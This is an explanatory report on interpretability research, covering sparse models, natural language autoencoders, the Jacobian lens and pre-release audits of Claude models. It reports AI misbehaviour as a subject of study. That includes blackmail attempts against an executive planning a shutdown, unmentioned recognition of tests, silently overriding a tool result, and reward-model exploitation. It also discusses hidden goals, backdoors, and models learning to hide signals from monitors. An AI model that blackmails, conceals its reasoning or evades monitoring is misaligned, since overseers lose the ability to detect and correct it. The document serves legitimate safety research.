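Training sparse models is the only change that makes both the attention and MLP layers readable, but it also requires by far the most compute. In the forum post announcing the sparse models (leogao, 2025), Gao thought it unlikely that anyone would ever use the method to pretrain frontier models directly. In a reply, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to larger circuits, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves many more than two neurons and two attention channels. The weak result for softmax linear units at 64 layers gives this objection some support. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that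 have no simple description.

One reply is that small readable models are useful for testing methods. Normally, nobody knows which features an SAE ought to find. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and only the eight strongest active on any token. Descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and an eighth as many neurons. (Guessing would give 50%.)

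Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and checked whether they recovered its neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. This is good evidence for preferring transcoders, but neither method fully recovered the neurons, even though they were as sparse as both methods assume and the dictionary was exactly the right size.

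They also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, many of them unrelated. They deliberately gave the dense layer too few neurons, so the result shows how superposition can arise but not how common it is in models trained directly on text. Cammarata made a vision model readable by changing only its architecture, which suggests that some ordinary models may need much less superposition.

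Another reply is to connect a sparse model to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each layer that translates activations in both directions. They trained the pair to match the dense model's predictions even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

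These two edits show that the dense model represents the same properties in a place where the bridge can locate them, which an edit with SAE features could also have shown. They don't show that the dense model computes those properties in the same way. The bracket circuit is somewhat better evidence of that, because it predicted a mistake that dense models also made, although those models might lose count for a different reason.

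Bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on all kinds of text would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest doing it only for a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusals. The sparse model would then explain the frontier model only on similar texts, and researchers would have to know in advance which texts to include.

Developers could also build readability into the models they release, but Elhage and colleagues expected companies to resist paying millions of dollars more for a model that performs no better. Sparse attention is easier to justify on cost because it modifies a model the company already has. Combining it with sparse weights, or with other ways to make the MLP layers readable, is still future work.

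## Audits of deployed models and the case for partial explanation

Before a company releases a model, its researchers need to know whether the model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. They can't wait for a full explanation of every layer. Two methods from 2026 read what a model represents at a given moment without explaining how the model computed it. Both methods read the residual stream. Attention and MLP layers write to the same stream, so neither method shows which kind of layer produced the content.

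### Turning an activation into text

With an SAE, someone still has to work out what each feature means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead rewrites an activation as a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they built NLAs at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a vector h from one layer and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared error, and the researchers report the result as a share of variance:

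variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that make those errors smaller. At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received such a vector as input, so the researchers started both copies on examples in which Claude Opus 4.5 had read a passage and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

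This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true, and the two copies could even have developed a private code. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Accurate reconstruction does not show that the ordinary meaning of a description is correct. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which the starting examples were all implausible statements. The finished NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

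The descriptions produced by Anthropic's NLAs also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't make them rarer. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the passage, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model concluded from it.

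### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because they led to a specific guess that the researchers could check without an NLA.

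In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An NLA can't show how this happened, so the researchers used an attribution graph, in which features for the earlier answer outweighed those for the tool's result.

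Editing a description can also test whether its content affects behaviour. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one position, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt. A similar edit, meant to change the rhyme the model had planned for a couplet, worked only about half the time.

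The researchers also estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic generally lowered the rate, as expected if the measure tracks what the model represents.

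The 5% threshold is uncertain because it is based on only 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work. Two of them (4%) counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%. The rule also magnifies small grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware by chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything. The measure can also miss awareness. In a blackmail scenario, it found less than the model's own written reasoning revealed, because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentences.

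Finally, they tested whether NLAs help an investigator find a planted problem, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model had picked up 47 odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find both the habits and their common cause. Agents with an NLA could do so without seeing any of the training data, while SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. Agents that could search all the training data also did better with an NLA. But NLAs didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining texts, because those agents quickly found the planted documents there.

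The result also depended on the layer. An NLA just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, which the researchers were looking for. Another, two thirds of the way through, produced descriptions of some of the habits but not of their cause.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Transcripts in real audits are often longer, so auditors have to choose which positions to read.

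### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method reads an activation as a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret what neurons write. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer l, the researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

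J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation by J(l), and then by the matrix that normally produces the model's output scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The few highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general meaning from its use in one context. Suppose a push along direction A raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in 600 of the 1,000 prompts, and a push along direction B raises the score of "eight" by 2 in only one. The averages are 0.3 and 0.002, so the lens associates A with "spider" but hardly associates B with "eight".

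For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of Anthropic's models. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

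Only about 25 of these directions are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for all the combinations that a small number of these directions can form. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. In global workspace theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many processes. They claim a similarity of function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

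The model's weights partly fit this picture. Middle MLP layers amplify J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads passes J-space content between positions. Removing the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate at which the model correctly reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%. These results connect the lens to both kinds of layer, but they don't explain how either computes its output.

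Others can repeat much of this work on open models. Neuronpedia provides lenses for 36 of them, the largest with 70 billion weights. It also hosts an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. This NLA works for simple concepts but did not reproduce the finding about planned rhymes.

### What the other nine tenths do

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. But variance measures size, and a small component can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector.

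| What the researchers exchanged | Model reports the new item (among its top five answers) | Two-step answer changes as expected |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the first experiment and 10% to 15% in the second. Preventing the outside part from influencing the J-space in later layers reduced the outside part's success rate in the second experiment from 28% to 6%.

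The first experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so those directions were bound to affect what the model reports. The researchers also scaled both parts to the same size, which made the inside part much larger than it normally is. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that the model uses these directions for intermediate steps.

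Much of what lies outside the J-space is what the model needs to write ordinary text. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. It then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must also have had information about the language outside the J-space, and it used that information to continue the passage.

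The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero when the range was wide. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a text was almost unchanged. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech, grammar and simple recall.

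These experiments identify only some of what lies outside the J-space. Some of the rest may be concepts that the lens can't name, because it has one direction per token and many concepts need several tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives almost nothing readable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this reflects the model or a fault of the lens. The lens does seem to miss something, because they found that in some layers the SAE features closest to the J-space were amplified even more than the J-lens directions themselves.

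The share of variance an NLA explains doesn't show whether the part it leaves out matters. The part of a concept vector that mattered most for what the model reported accounted for about 7% of the variance, and an NLA that explains 60% to 80% of the variance leaves out 20% to 40%.

### What a reading can establish

A blackmail scenario shows how much researchers can learn about a model without explaining it completely. In the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed about 27 directions for words like "fake" and "simulation". With these removed, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down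 from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

The model had therefore recognized the test, and this had helped to prevent blackmail. Researchers could reach that conclusion without understanding the other nine tenths of the activations. The experiment also showed that the original result of 0 in 180 had partly measured the model's ability to spot a test. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

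A reading that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. The model may represent an intention at another layer or position, in a form the lens can't translate into words, or not as a separate concept at all. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar possibility for NLAs, that a model with a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger) might be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it.

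### Changes of course at the laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argued that researchers should choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks. Its main example was an earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% after researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests.

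The team also drew on its own disappointment with SAEs, which it had spent much of 2024 improving. The SAEs' reconstruction scores had risen, but the team couldn't say what a given score meant for understanding a model. It had expected classifiers built from SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt "far out of reach". They did not rule out that it could work with more time, and they did not ask others to stop trying.

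Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of the ambitious aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models' written reasoning may become a poorer guide to their behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another was that AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

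Both statements are judgements about what is worth doing now, not proofs that full explanation is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. The judgements are still informative because these teams had more experience with the ambitious approach than almost anyone else.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on models whose weights are mostly zero, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He gave two main reasons. The first is that knowing the mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming (behaving well only to serve a hidden goal). The second is that advanced systems will probably look very different from current models, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

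Gao acknowledged that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures of explanation researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. Even in his sparse models, neurons chosen at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team selected. He proposed a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as the next milestone, but conceded that full understanding might not be possible.

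### Whether ruling out hidden behaviour needs full coverage

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model will never sabotage its users' code. Researchers who had explained 95% of the model could still have missed a mechanism that is active only when a rare phrase appears, because it might lie in the other 5%. Testing the model on more text wouldn't rule out such a mechanism, since the phrase might never come up. The claim therefore seems to need an explanation that covers almost all of the model and almost all possible inputs.

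This argument is sound as far as it goes if the goal is a guarantee. A commenter on Gao's essay accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and considered that unattainable. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

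A guarantee against sabotage doesn't require explaining every part of a model, only showing that the unexplained parts can't cause sabotage. Bushnaq and colleagues tried something similar on a small model by letting an adversary alter all the pieces of the weights that were supposedly unnecessary. The adversary could wreck the model's predictions, so this approach can't yet provide a guarantee either.

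If an audit doesn't have to provide a guarantee, the coverage it needs depends on how a harmful mechanism is built. Suppose the mechanism involves ten neurons and researchers correctly understand a random half of all neurons. The chance that they understand none of the ten is about one in 1,000, so near-complete coverage may be unnecessary. But understanding one neuron may not reveal what all ten do together, and the gaps in current methods are not random. The J-lens misses practised behaviour, attribution graphs fail to trace the computation on scrambled text, and an NLA covers only one layer, so a harmful mechanism could fall entirely within one of these gaps.

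Defenders of partial tools reply that no other safeguard offers a guarantee, so it is fair to judge the tools by whether developers know more with them than without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a tool detects such a goal 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. An alarm raises the chance of a hidden goal to 57%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to 4.5%, and a second, independent tool with the same error rates that also finds nothing lowers it to 1.9%. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate. The absence of one is somewhat reassuring, but not enough for a decision with very high stakes.

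The second tool helps only if it detects goals that the first one misses. The J-lens and NLAs both depend on what a model can put into words, so they may well fail on the same cases. An attribution graph or a search of the training data would probably add more. The 60% is also only an assumption. Researchers mostly measure detection on models they have deliberately misaligned, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder or easier to find.

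*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that NLAs fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be invented. This is too harsh a judgment of their use so far, since the NLA helped people find the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. The objection is stronger against using NLAs as automatic alarms, where nobody would check each description by another method.

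Partial tools also become less useful if developers train models to pass them. Lindsey wants interpretability to help catch misaligned behaviour during training as well as after release. Another reader of Gao's essay pointed out that acting on a signal from these tools rewards models for hiding what it measures, and that training directly against the signal would encourage this fastest. If a developer retrains a model until the lens no longer gives "leverage" or "threat", the model may have stopped considering blackmail, or it may now represent blackmail in a way the lens can't read.
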